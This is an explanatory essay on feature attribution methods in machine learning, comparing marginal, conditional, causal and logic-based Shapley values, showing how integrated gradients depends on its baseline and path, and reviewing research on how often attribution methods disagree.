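Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct in general. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the software. Ana's income and debt may affect each other, but changing the income on the form doesn't change the debt field. So to learn how one field affects the output, an analyst should set that field and let the others vary as they usually do, which is the marginal rule. On this view, Kernel SHAP already computed the right quantity, and it was a mistake to try to improve it with better conditional estimates.

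Their experiments support this less well than their argument does. In one, they picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, marginal scores came closer than conditional scores to the "true" contributions. But the paper defines a true contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was almost certain to favor marginal scores.

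Chen and colleagues, whose lending and leukaemia experiments favoured different versions, argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the data. They also got some of the benefits of the conditional version without computing it. Their first gene model used the lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. When they switched to the elastic net, which spreads weight over the group, marginal scores recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the new model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, so a scientist may do better to change the model than to switch to conditional scores.

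Researchers have not settled on one version. In 2019, Frye and colleagues described the marginal version as standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version that way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both when testing for unequal treatment on four prediction tasks from US census data. Comparing both seems safest for an audit.

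### Bringing in causes

Neither version accounts for which features cause which. Frye and colleagues add this information by giving up the symmetry axiom. Their asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects. An analyst who cares more about immediate causes can reverse the order.

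*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps symmetry but changes the value function. The new function sets the known features to their values, lets the other features change in response, and averages the model's output. An analyst can also split each score into a direct effect through the model and an indirect effect through other features. The analyst does not need to know every causal link. For example, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), which studies a robot that moves a lever, supplies a list of feature groups in which each group depends on the groups before it.

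The two proposals can disagree. For the pair of equal features and the model x₁, they give these scores:

| Why the features are equal | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| something else causes both | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |

If x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric version gives all the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. This makes sense if the aim is to trace an outcome to its root cause. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and averaged the scores over many people. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status and education, sex got the largest score, because it predicts many of the later features.

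Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. It is also hard to avoid, because one cannot tell from the data alone which row of the table applies.

### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

Shapley scores can be surprising even when features are independent, in which case the marginal and conditional versions agree and there are no causal links between features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the explained input is (1, 1).

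| Known features | Average output v |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These changes of +1/4 and −1/4 average to 0, so x₁ scores 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 1/2, and fixing it second changes nothing, so x₂ scores 1/4. Yet once x₁ is fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂.

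The zero score for x₁ is an average over four baselines. x₁ scores +1/2 compared with (0, 0), −1/2 compared with (0, 1), and 0 compared with each of the two baselines where x₁ = 1. So x₁ matters in half of the comparisons, but its scores there have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. At (1, 1), x₁ then scores 0 and x₂ scores α, for any nonzero α. With α = 100, x₂ scores 100 even though it has no effect on the prediction once x₁ is fixed. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous function with the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the tree's sudden jumps.

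A less abstract example appears in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), by Marques-Silva and Huang. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Two decision trees both predict 1 for every honours student. They differ only for arts students without honours, for whom the first tree predicts 4 or 7 activities, depending on whether the student comes from a rural or an urban home, and the second predicts 2 or 3. Other students without honours get 0. Here are the scores for an urban honours student in the sciences:

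| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| honours | 0 | 0.28 |
| urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honours status goes from last place to first because of predictions about students who are neither in honours nor in the sciences.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every Boolean function of four variables and found that more than 99% had at least one kind of mismatch between a feature's score and its logical role. None had the complete reversal seen in the first college tree, where the only feature that matters gets a score of zero and all the others get nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that lesser reversals, in which a feature with no role outranks one that has a role, occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. These counts give every function equal weight, so they are weak evidence of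 how often a trained model would mislead its users.

### A value function built on logic

This work defines a feature's logical role in terms of sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the regression tree, the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. For numerical outputs, the analyst can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same.

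*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presented the mismatches as a reason to distrust Shapley values as measures of importance. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, from the same group, attributed the mismatches to the value function and kept the Shapley value. They set v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and v(S) = 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, v is 1 exactly when x₁ is known, so the scores are (1, 0). In general, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

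The repair is slow to compute exactly because it requires testing many sets of features for sufficiency, and for complex models even one test can be very slow. According to the 2026 paper, no known algorithm computes the exact scores in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The group's software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only against a finite sample of inputs, which makes each test fast. On handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower than SHAP on some small datasets.

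Létoffé and colleagues then compared the feature rankings from the two programs on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. With SHAP's scores ranked by absolute size, the average was 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flowers and 0 for a neural network on digits. They describe the results as showing "essentially no correlation", which is fair for the digits but not for the irises. Low overlap would also show that SHAP is wrong only if one already accepts logical relevance as the standard.

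That standard also has drawbacks. The repaired scores always sum to 1, so Ana would no longer learn whether her debt raised or lowered her chances. They can ignore how much each feature affects the output. For 100x₁ + x₂ with independent binary features, guaranteeing the exact output requires fixing both features, so each gets 1/2. Allowing a tolerance of 1 changes the scores to 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the tolerance is another setting that someone must choose.

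Testing against a sample also raises the earlier dispute again. In the example with two equal features, suppose the model is x₁ and the sample contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every sampled input with x₂ = 1 has an output of 1, so x₂ counts as sufficient and the scores are (1/2, 1/2). If the test also includes the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), x₂ is no longer sufficient and the scores are (1, 0).

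### What moved the output away from its average?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to find sufficient features. Kumar and colleagues, though critical of SHAP, accept that its scores can be read as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. Janzing and colleagues use a similar framing, which they find especially useful for explaining outliers.

In the regression tree, the output of 1 is 1/4 above the average of 3/4. Someone who learns only that x₂ = 1 should expect a higher output than before, and should lower that expectation if they then learn that x₁ = 1. If they learn that x₁ = 1 first, they should instead raise their expectation. These two effects of x₁ = 1 cancel out, so its score of zero is correct. The scores for the college trees also make sense, because changing the predictions for arts students changes the average and therefore the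 difference that the scores account for.

This reply is enough to show that the scores contain no mathematical error, but it is a weaker defense of how people describe them. The average used for comparison may not be the output for any input, and no input to the tree returns 3/4. At (1, 1), the tree would return 1 whatever the value of x₂, so learning x₂ changed the expectation of someone who did not yet know x₁, but x₂ did not change the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko took a score of zero to mean that a feature had no influence on the prediction. This is false for x₁, since changing it from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3/2.

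## Why do integrated gradients change with the baseline and the path?

Integrated gradients needs a complete reference input, called the baseline, and a path from it to the input being explained. It never removes a feature, so it needs no rule for filling one in. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² is a simple example of how each choice affects the attributions. Its output at (1, 1) is 1, and its partial derivatives are x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂.

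### Two baselines with the same output

From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise by 1, and both equal t at a fraction t of the way along the line. The scores are:

- x₁: 1 × ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3
- x₂: 1 × ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1, so the point on the line is (2 − t, t):

- x₁: −1 × ∫₀¹ t² dt = −1/3
- x₂: 1 × ∫₀¹ 2(2 − t)t dt = 4/3

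Both baselines have an output of 0, and both pairs of scores sum to 1, yet the first score changes sign. Raising x₁ raises the output along both lines, but x₁ is higher in the input than in the first baseline and lower than in the second. The first Shapley value with a single baseline changes sign in the same way, as the pair goes from (1/2, 1/2) to (−1/2, 3/2).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the scores then divide up the output itself. Here, every baseline (a, 0) has an output of 0, so an analyst can follow this rule and still get any score for x₁. The score for x₁ is (1 − a)/3, and x₂ gets the rest. With a = 1, x₂ gets all the credit, and with a = −2, x₁ does.

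"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" adds that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. Otherwise, someone could use a microscope photo as the baseline after altering it imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the alteration would show up in the explanation of an elephant photo. A black image and random noise both meet this requirement, and the paper's stated reason for preferring black is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

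### One baseline, several routes

The scores also depend on the path, even if the baseline stays at (0, 0). If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Moving x₂ then raises the output to 1, which makes the scores (0, 1). If x₂ moves first, the scores are (1, 0). Their average, (1/2, 1/2), is the Shapley value with this baseline.

Sun and Sundararajan trace such differences to the mixed derivative, which measures how strongly two features interact at each point. For x₁x₂² it is 2x₂. Because the output is 0 whenever either feature is 0, the whole output of 1 comes from interaction. We can picture this interaction as sand on the unit square, piled more thickly towards the top, where x₂ is large. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) divides the square in two. The amount of sand below the path is x₁'s attribution, and the amount above it is x₂'s. The diagonal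 has a third of the sand below it, so the attributions are (1/3, 2/3).

The straight line is also straight only in the variables the analyst happened to use. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search ads and on content ads:

| | Search price | Search clicks | Content price | Content clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 |

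Spending rose by $299, and both prices doubled. If the analyst treats the four columns as features, prices account for $150.50 of the increase. But the average price per click fell from about 50 cents to 4 cents, because most clicks are now cheap ones. If the analyst uses total clicks and average price as the features instead, price accounts for about −$2,397 and clicks for about +$2,696. Sun and Sundararajan reasonably consider the first analysis more meaningful, but both satisfy the axioms.

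### Why two axiomatic methods disagree on the same input

Both the Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy symmetry, and they still split x₁x₂² differently, because the axiom applies to different objects.

The Shapley value depends only on the values of f when each feature is either off (at its baseline value) or on (at its input value). With the baseline (0, 0), these are the values at the four corners of the square, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Swapping the features doesn't change them, so symmetry requires equal scores. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ have the same corner values, so they get the same scores.

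For integrated gradients, the symmetry axiom applies only to variables that are interchangeable across the whole function. Here x₁ and x₂ are not interchangeable, since f(1, 2) = 4 and f(2, 1) = 2, so scores of 1/3 and 2/3 do not violate the axiom.

For smooth functions, Shapley values approach integrated gradients when each feature changes in smaller and smaller steps. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's distance from the baseline to the input into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player and compute the players' Shapley values. For x₁x₂², the values of the x₁ steps add up to 1/3 + 1/(6m). This is 1/2, the ordinary Shapley value, with one step, 5/12 with two and 0.35 with ten. As m grows, the paths traced by random orderings of the steps concentrate around the straight line that integrated gradients uses.

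The two methods agree for every baseline and every input only if the diagonal of every rectangle divides the interaction between the two features equally. This requires the strength of the interaction to be the same at all values of both features, so the methods don't always agree when a product contains a higher power. They can still agree at particular points. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, both methods attribute 4 to each feature.

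Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each have a property that the other lacks. The Shapley value stays the same when a feature is recoded in a way that preserves order, so a bank gets the same attributions whether it records income or the logarithm of income. Integrated gradients can change. If an engineer stores the square of x₂ instead of x₂ and adjusts the model to match, the function x₁x₂² becomes a product of the two stored features, and the attributions change from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2).

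Integrated gradients can lower a feature's score when an increase in that feature raises the output. For example, suppose a bank lends the smaller of the amounts that income and collateral support, with collateral at 1 and a baseline of zero. When income rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the loan grows from 0.9 to 1, but income's integrated-gradients score drops from 0.9 to 0 because collateral now limits the loan. Income's Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

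The choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value depends partly on whether intermediate feature values are meaningful. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the straight line from a black image to a photo passes through darker versions of the photo, while the Shapley value requires images that mix black and original pixels. For a yes/no feature such as home ownership, the Shapley value suits the problem better, because integrated gradients uses values between yes and no, which don't appear in the bank's records.

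### Black pixels and shifted inputs

Every integrated gradient contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it. An explanation of why a network recognized a black cat can therefore leave out the fur, and the same can happen for a white cat with a white baseline.

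The same thing happens outside images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains predictions about the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose state circles around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all the variables seem to matter little near the centre. At least part of that pattern comes from the choice of baseline, because the variables are close to their baseline values there. The paper also warns that the system may never reach its average state, which is common when there are many variables.

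*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) tests whether attribution scores depend on the choice of zero point. The test shifts every input by a constant, adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same, and checks whether the scores change. In the example above, they do change if the analyst keeps an all-zeros baseline after the shift. Suppose an engineer stores x₁ as its difference from 2. The input (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and the adjusted model still returns 1. But the all-zeros baseline now corresponds to the original point (2, 0), so the scores change from (1/3, 2/3) to (−1/3, 4/3).

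Transforming the baseline in the same way as the data restores the original scores, as affine scale invariance guarantees. So the inconsistency comes from keeping the baseline at zero when the scale changes, not from the formula. Zero degrees is the freezing point of water in Celsius but far below freezing in Fahrenheit. Engineers also routinely subtract the average from each feature before training, which turns a baseline of zero into a baseline of the average. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) devotes part of a simulation study to how such scaling and encoding affect the quality of explanations.

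### Averaging over baselines, or choosing one to fit

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared common baselines in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). According to *FRInGe* (2026), they argued that each baseline makes a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and that this favours using a distribution of baselines over a single one. Expected gradients does this by drawing many baselines, usually from the training data, and averaging the integrated gradients. The marginal value function likewise averages the single-baseline value function over many baselines.

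Averaging reduces the influence of any one unusual baseline, but it can also hide effects. If half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (2, 0), the average scores for x₁x₂² are (0, 1). A reader would conclude that x₁ played no part, although it has a nonzero score with every baseline. Reporting the spread of the scores alongside the average would prevent this mistake.

The analyst also has to choose which data to draw the baseline from, and knowledge of the subject helps. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists want to distinguish from a signal, gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier that detects tumours in microscope slides, each represented as a collection of patches. A vector of zeros may carry an unintended meaning for the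 classifier, the dataset average leans towards the more common class, and a random slide may contain a tumour. So for a slide with a tumour, the paper draws the baseline from slides without one.

### Blurred, guided and learned routes

Straight paths from a black image tend to give speckled attribution maps, and many researchers have tried other paths. One method starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photo and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. Other methods learn a generative model of realistic images and keep the path within the images it can produce.

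*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the baseline from the image and splits the difference into layers with a standard matrix decomposition. The path adds the layers in order, from broad structure to fine detail. A setting controls how much the layers overlap, and at full overlap the path becomes the ordinary straight line. On photos of pets, raising this setting from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the method's test score from 0.52 to 0.36, slightly below the straight line's 0.38.

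The axioms give little help in choosing among these routes. Kim and colleagues concede that the usual axioms constrain the attribution rule but not the path, whether that path is the straight line or their own. Their claim that their method keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients is too strong. When layers partly cancel, a pixel can overshoot its final value and come back, and a route that doubles back can give a feature an unwarranted negative score, as the loop around the unit square did. Guided routes have a different problem, which is that they depend on the model, so linearity fails.

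The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) keeps the straight line but divides each step's credit differently. At each point, it turns the squared slopes into positive shares that sum to 1, and a temperature setting controls how equal the shares are. Completeness still holds, but the dummy axiom fails because even a pixel with a slope of zero gets a positive share, so a pixel that doesn't affect the network's output can get credit.

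### Numerical error in the integral

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. For x₁x₂² and the baseline (0, 0), ten points give (0.385, 0.77) if each step uses the slope at its far end, as in the original formula. These scores sum to 1.155 instead of 1. A hundred points bring the sum to 1.015. Using the slope in the middle of each step gives a sum of 0.9975 with only ten points, so changing where the slope is taken can reduce the error more than adding steps.

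Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the approximation within 5%, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores sum to the difference in output and to add steps if they don't. This check is useful, but it can miss errors in different features that cancel. For example, from the baseline (2, 0), using the slope at the far end of each of ten steps gives scores of (−0.385, 1.43). Their sum, 1.045, is within 5% of the correct value, but the first score is 15% too large in magnitude.

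### Do tests favour one baseline or route?

Two common tests use the scores to rank the pixels. The insertion test starts with an empty image, puts back the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network regains its confidence. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly confidence falls. Kim and colleagues subtract the deletion result from the insertion result, so higher numbers are better. For 500 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, they got these results on one network:

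| Baseline | Straight line | Guided | Coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy nearly doubles the result for the straight line. The three routes also rank in a different order in every row. Kim and colleagues' own method varies least, as they emphasize, but the guided route beats it when the baseline is the average colour.

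The table also suggests that researchers may be crediting some routes with gains that come from the baseline. In the paper's main comparison on the same network, the gradually sharpened route, which starts from a blurred image, scored 0.312, while a straight line from black scored 0.159. But a straight line from a blurred image scored 0.304. These numbers come from separate runs, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the route itself adds little.

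Results from other networks make a general ranking of the paths look unlikely. Myana and colleagues compared straight, blurred and guided paths on six networks. In the insertion test, the straight path did best on three networks, the guided path on two and the blurred path on one. In the deletion test, the guided path came last on all six. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet results, by contrast, the straight path did worse than the other two on every network they tested.

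These tests also depend on a baseline, because removing a pixel means replacing it with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photos, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero reduces the output by the feature's coefficient times its value, which is its integrated gradient from a baseline of zero, so integrated gradients is among the best possible methods. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the coefficient, so the plain gradient does best. A researcher who uses black as both the baseline and the replacement has therefore partly decided the result in advance.

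The insertion test ranked methods more consistently across 11 replacements, but for a poor reason. About 80% of the insertion result accumulated while the images were still unlike anything in the training data, so a method scores well if it quickly makes an image look more like that data. Picard and colleagues found that no existing replacement both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic to the network. They propose optimizing an image until the network's second-to-last layer is all zeros, which improves the trade-off but ties the baseline to one network.

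Kim and colleagues also ran checks that don't replace pixels. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 67% of cases with their path and 65% with the blurred one. The gap is small, and a pixel outside the object can be a correct answer if the network uses it. In a butterfly photo from Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, the leaf also gets credit, and a network may well use leaves to recognize butterflies.

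### Is the baseline part of the question?

Sarpong and Commey's defence for x₁x₂, that changing the baseline changes the question, also applies here. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because "it states the question being asked". On this view, the score of −1/3 is right because x₁ fell from its value at (2, 0), which made the output lower than it would otherwise have been.

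This is a good reply when someone has a specific comparison in mind. Sun and Sundararajan designed their method for such cases. A fund manager wants to know why a portfolio did better or worse than its benchmark, and an advertiser wants to know why spending changed since last week. In both cases, the two things being compared are on record. The tumour study is close to these cases, because a pathologist wants to know what distinguishes a diseased slide from a healthy one.

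This reply is weaker for most image explanations, because few people who ask why a network classified an image as a cat want to know why it didn't respond as it would to a black rectangle. Researchers who choose whichever baseline does best in a deletion test are tuning a setting, and they may end up answering a question that no user asked. Users also often see a coloured map without any mention of the baseline, so the comparison can't clarify the question for them.

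The reply also doesn't justify the choice of path. For x₁x₂², the baseline (0, 0) fixes the question, but (1/3, 2/3), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) are all complete answers to it. Sometimes the order in which the inputs actually changed determines the path. For the firm that buys a good abroad, the straight line attributed 62.3 to the price, 15.1 to the exchange rate and 8.6 to the amount. If the firm's books show that these rose one after another in that order, the path that spending actually took gives 44, 24 and 18. A photo has no such history, since it didn't start as a black or blurred image and gradually become the photo.

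## How often do methods disagree about the same prediction in practice?

A function like x₁x₂² shows that methods can disagree, but not how often they disagree on a bank's model or a news classifier. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement, then measured disagreement on real data.

### What counts as a disagreement

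Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited the participants through the companies' explainability groups, so the results may not hold for SHAP users who aren't specialists.

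All but one of the 25 thought that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods give a loan applicant these scores:

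| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| income | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| debt | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| job | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| age | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Ranked by size, ignoring the sign, A's order is income, debt, job, age, and B's is income, job, debt, age. Four of the measures look only at the top k features, and here k is 3:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| feature agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain | 3/3 |
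| rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| rank correlation | similarity of the two orders over a chosen set of features, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.8 |
| pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

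The same two explanations agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. Feature agreement also depends on k. With k = 2, it drops to 1/2, because A's top two features are income and debt, while B's are income and job.

### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants with twenty. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model. They did not use the gradient methods on the tree models, which have no gradients. They also explained predictions from a network that sorts news sentences by topic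 and one that labels photos.

On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods' feature rankings were closer to reversed than to identical. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient times the input, but agreement between these two groups was consistently weaker.

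Feature agreement on COMPAS was higher than rank agreement, partly because it is higher by chance. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average. Random lists would have the same feature in the same position only 14% of the time.

Disagreement was worse for text. The comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict because one extra word at the top of a list shifts every word below it. The plain gradient and the gradient times the input shared 61% of their top words in any order, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Kernel SHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME.

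For photos, agreement varied with what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because these are different pairs of methods, feature size may not explain the whole gap.

### Straight lines fitted to different neighbourhoods

Why would the methods fall into groups? Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including all six above, do the same kind of job. Each one approximates the model f with a linear function g near the input x₀, by choosing the g that minimizes

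E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f at the changed input. The methods differ only in these two choices:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | points extremely close to the input | the slope of f |
| SmoothGrad | points scattered around the input | the slope of f |
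| integrated gradients | points on the line from zero to the input | the slope of f |
| LIME | the input with some features set to zero, weighted by closeness to the input | the output of f |
| Kernel SHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | the output of f |

For the function x₁² + 5x₂ at (3, 3), with a baseline of zero, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give (6, 5), so they rank x₁ first. Integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all give (9, 15), so they rank x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because the function is more sensitive to x₁ near the input, but x₂ contributes more to the total change from the baseline.

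Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood to include an input where the explanation fits poorly. That neighbourhood may be far from any input a user cares about, so the theorem rules out a universally best method but doesn't show that disagreements in practice are large.

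If the model is linear, d is zero, but the methods can still disagree. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1) and integrated gradients gives (2, 5), because it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the coefficients, because they think an explanation should recover the model whenever it can. For continuous data, these include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients without the multiplication. The recommendation suits someone who wants to know how the output responds to a change. But without the multiplication, integrated gradients loses completeness, which Ana needs if she wants to account for her missing 0.15.

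### What makes disagreement larger or smaller

Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, which fits this account, since a line describes a more curved model less well. Disagreement did not change drastically across four tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest one.

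In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright trace most of the disagreement to baselines. In one of their simulations, a feature x₂ has a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 1 in the output. Its average score is about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with its mean as the baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore move x₂ from the top of a ranking to the bottom, even though its scores under the two baselines rise and fall together across inputs.

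They then trained hundreds of networks on simulated data and checked how closely each feature's scores tracked its true effect across inputs. After they centred the continuous features on zero and gave each category its own column, most methods tracked the true effects well and agreed with each other. Plain gradients tracked the effects poorly, but they were very good at distinguishing relevant features from irrelevant ones.

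Koenen and Wright go too far in concluding that their results contradict the disagreement problem. Their measure ignores constant shifts in the scores, but such shifts can reorder the ranking Ana sees for a single prediction. Their simulated data also had no correlated features or interactions. When a model has no interactions, integrated gradients and Shapley values are identical for a shared baseline, so close agreement was to be expected. *GRANITE* (2026) names interactions and dependence between features as the two main sources of disagreement, and searches for regions of the data where the methods agree.

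*Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test how the kind of complexity found in medical records affects disagreement between feature importance methods. The researchers modified real data, including two datasets from Dutch general practitioners, to vary one element of complexity at a time. *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* (Markus, Kors and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the group's work, reports that different importance methods give different explanations on health data. It suggests that models simple enough to read directly may be preferable.

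Methods can disagree widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and records the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11. However, permutation importance describes a whole dataset, so this is weak evidence about explanations for individual patients.

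Recent comparisons on language tasks are mostly descriptive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains a classifier of toxic comments and finds that SHAP concentrates credit on a few words while integrated gradients spreads it more widely. *DMDIntel* (2026) explains two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and finds that both methods concentrate credit on a short list of words. So SHAP may not be the more concentrated method on every language task. *DMDIntel* also finds that integrated gradients' attributions change more between the two models than those of the method it proposes.

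### How data scientists choose

Krishna and colleagues ran a second study with 25 people, about half of them from universities. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which explanation in each pair they would rely on. 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree", but this figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly.

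Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient times input in only 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. One participant called integrated gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms". But SmoothGrad measures the slope near the input, and the axioms don't show that it gets this slope wrong.

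In another third of the reasons, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing this way is risky because people often want an explanation to find out whether a model does something unexpected. An auditor who trusts the more plausible list could throw out the one that shows a model relying on race.

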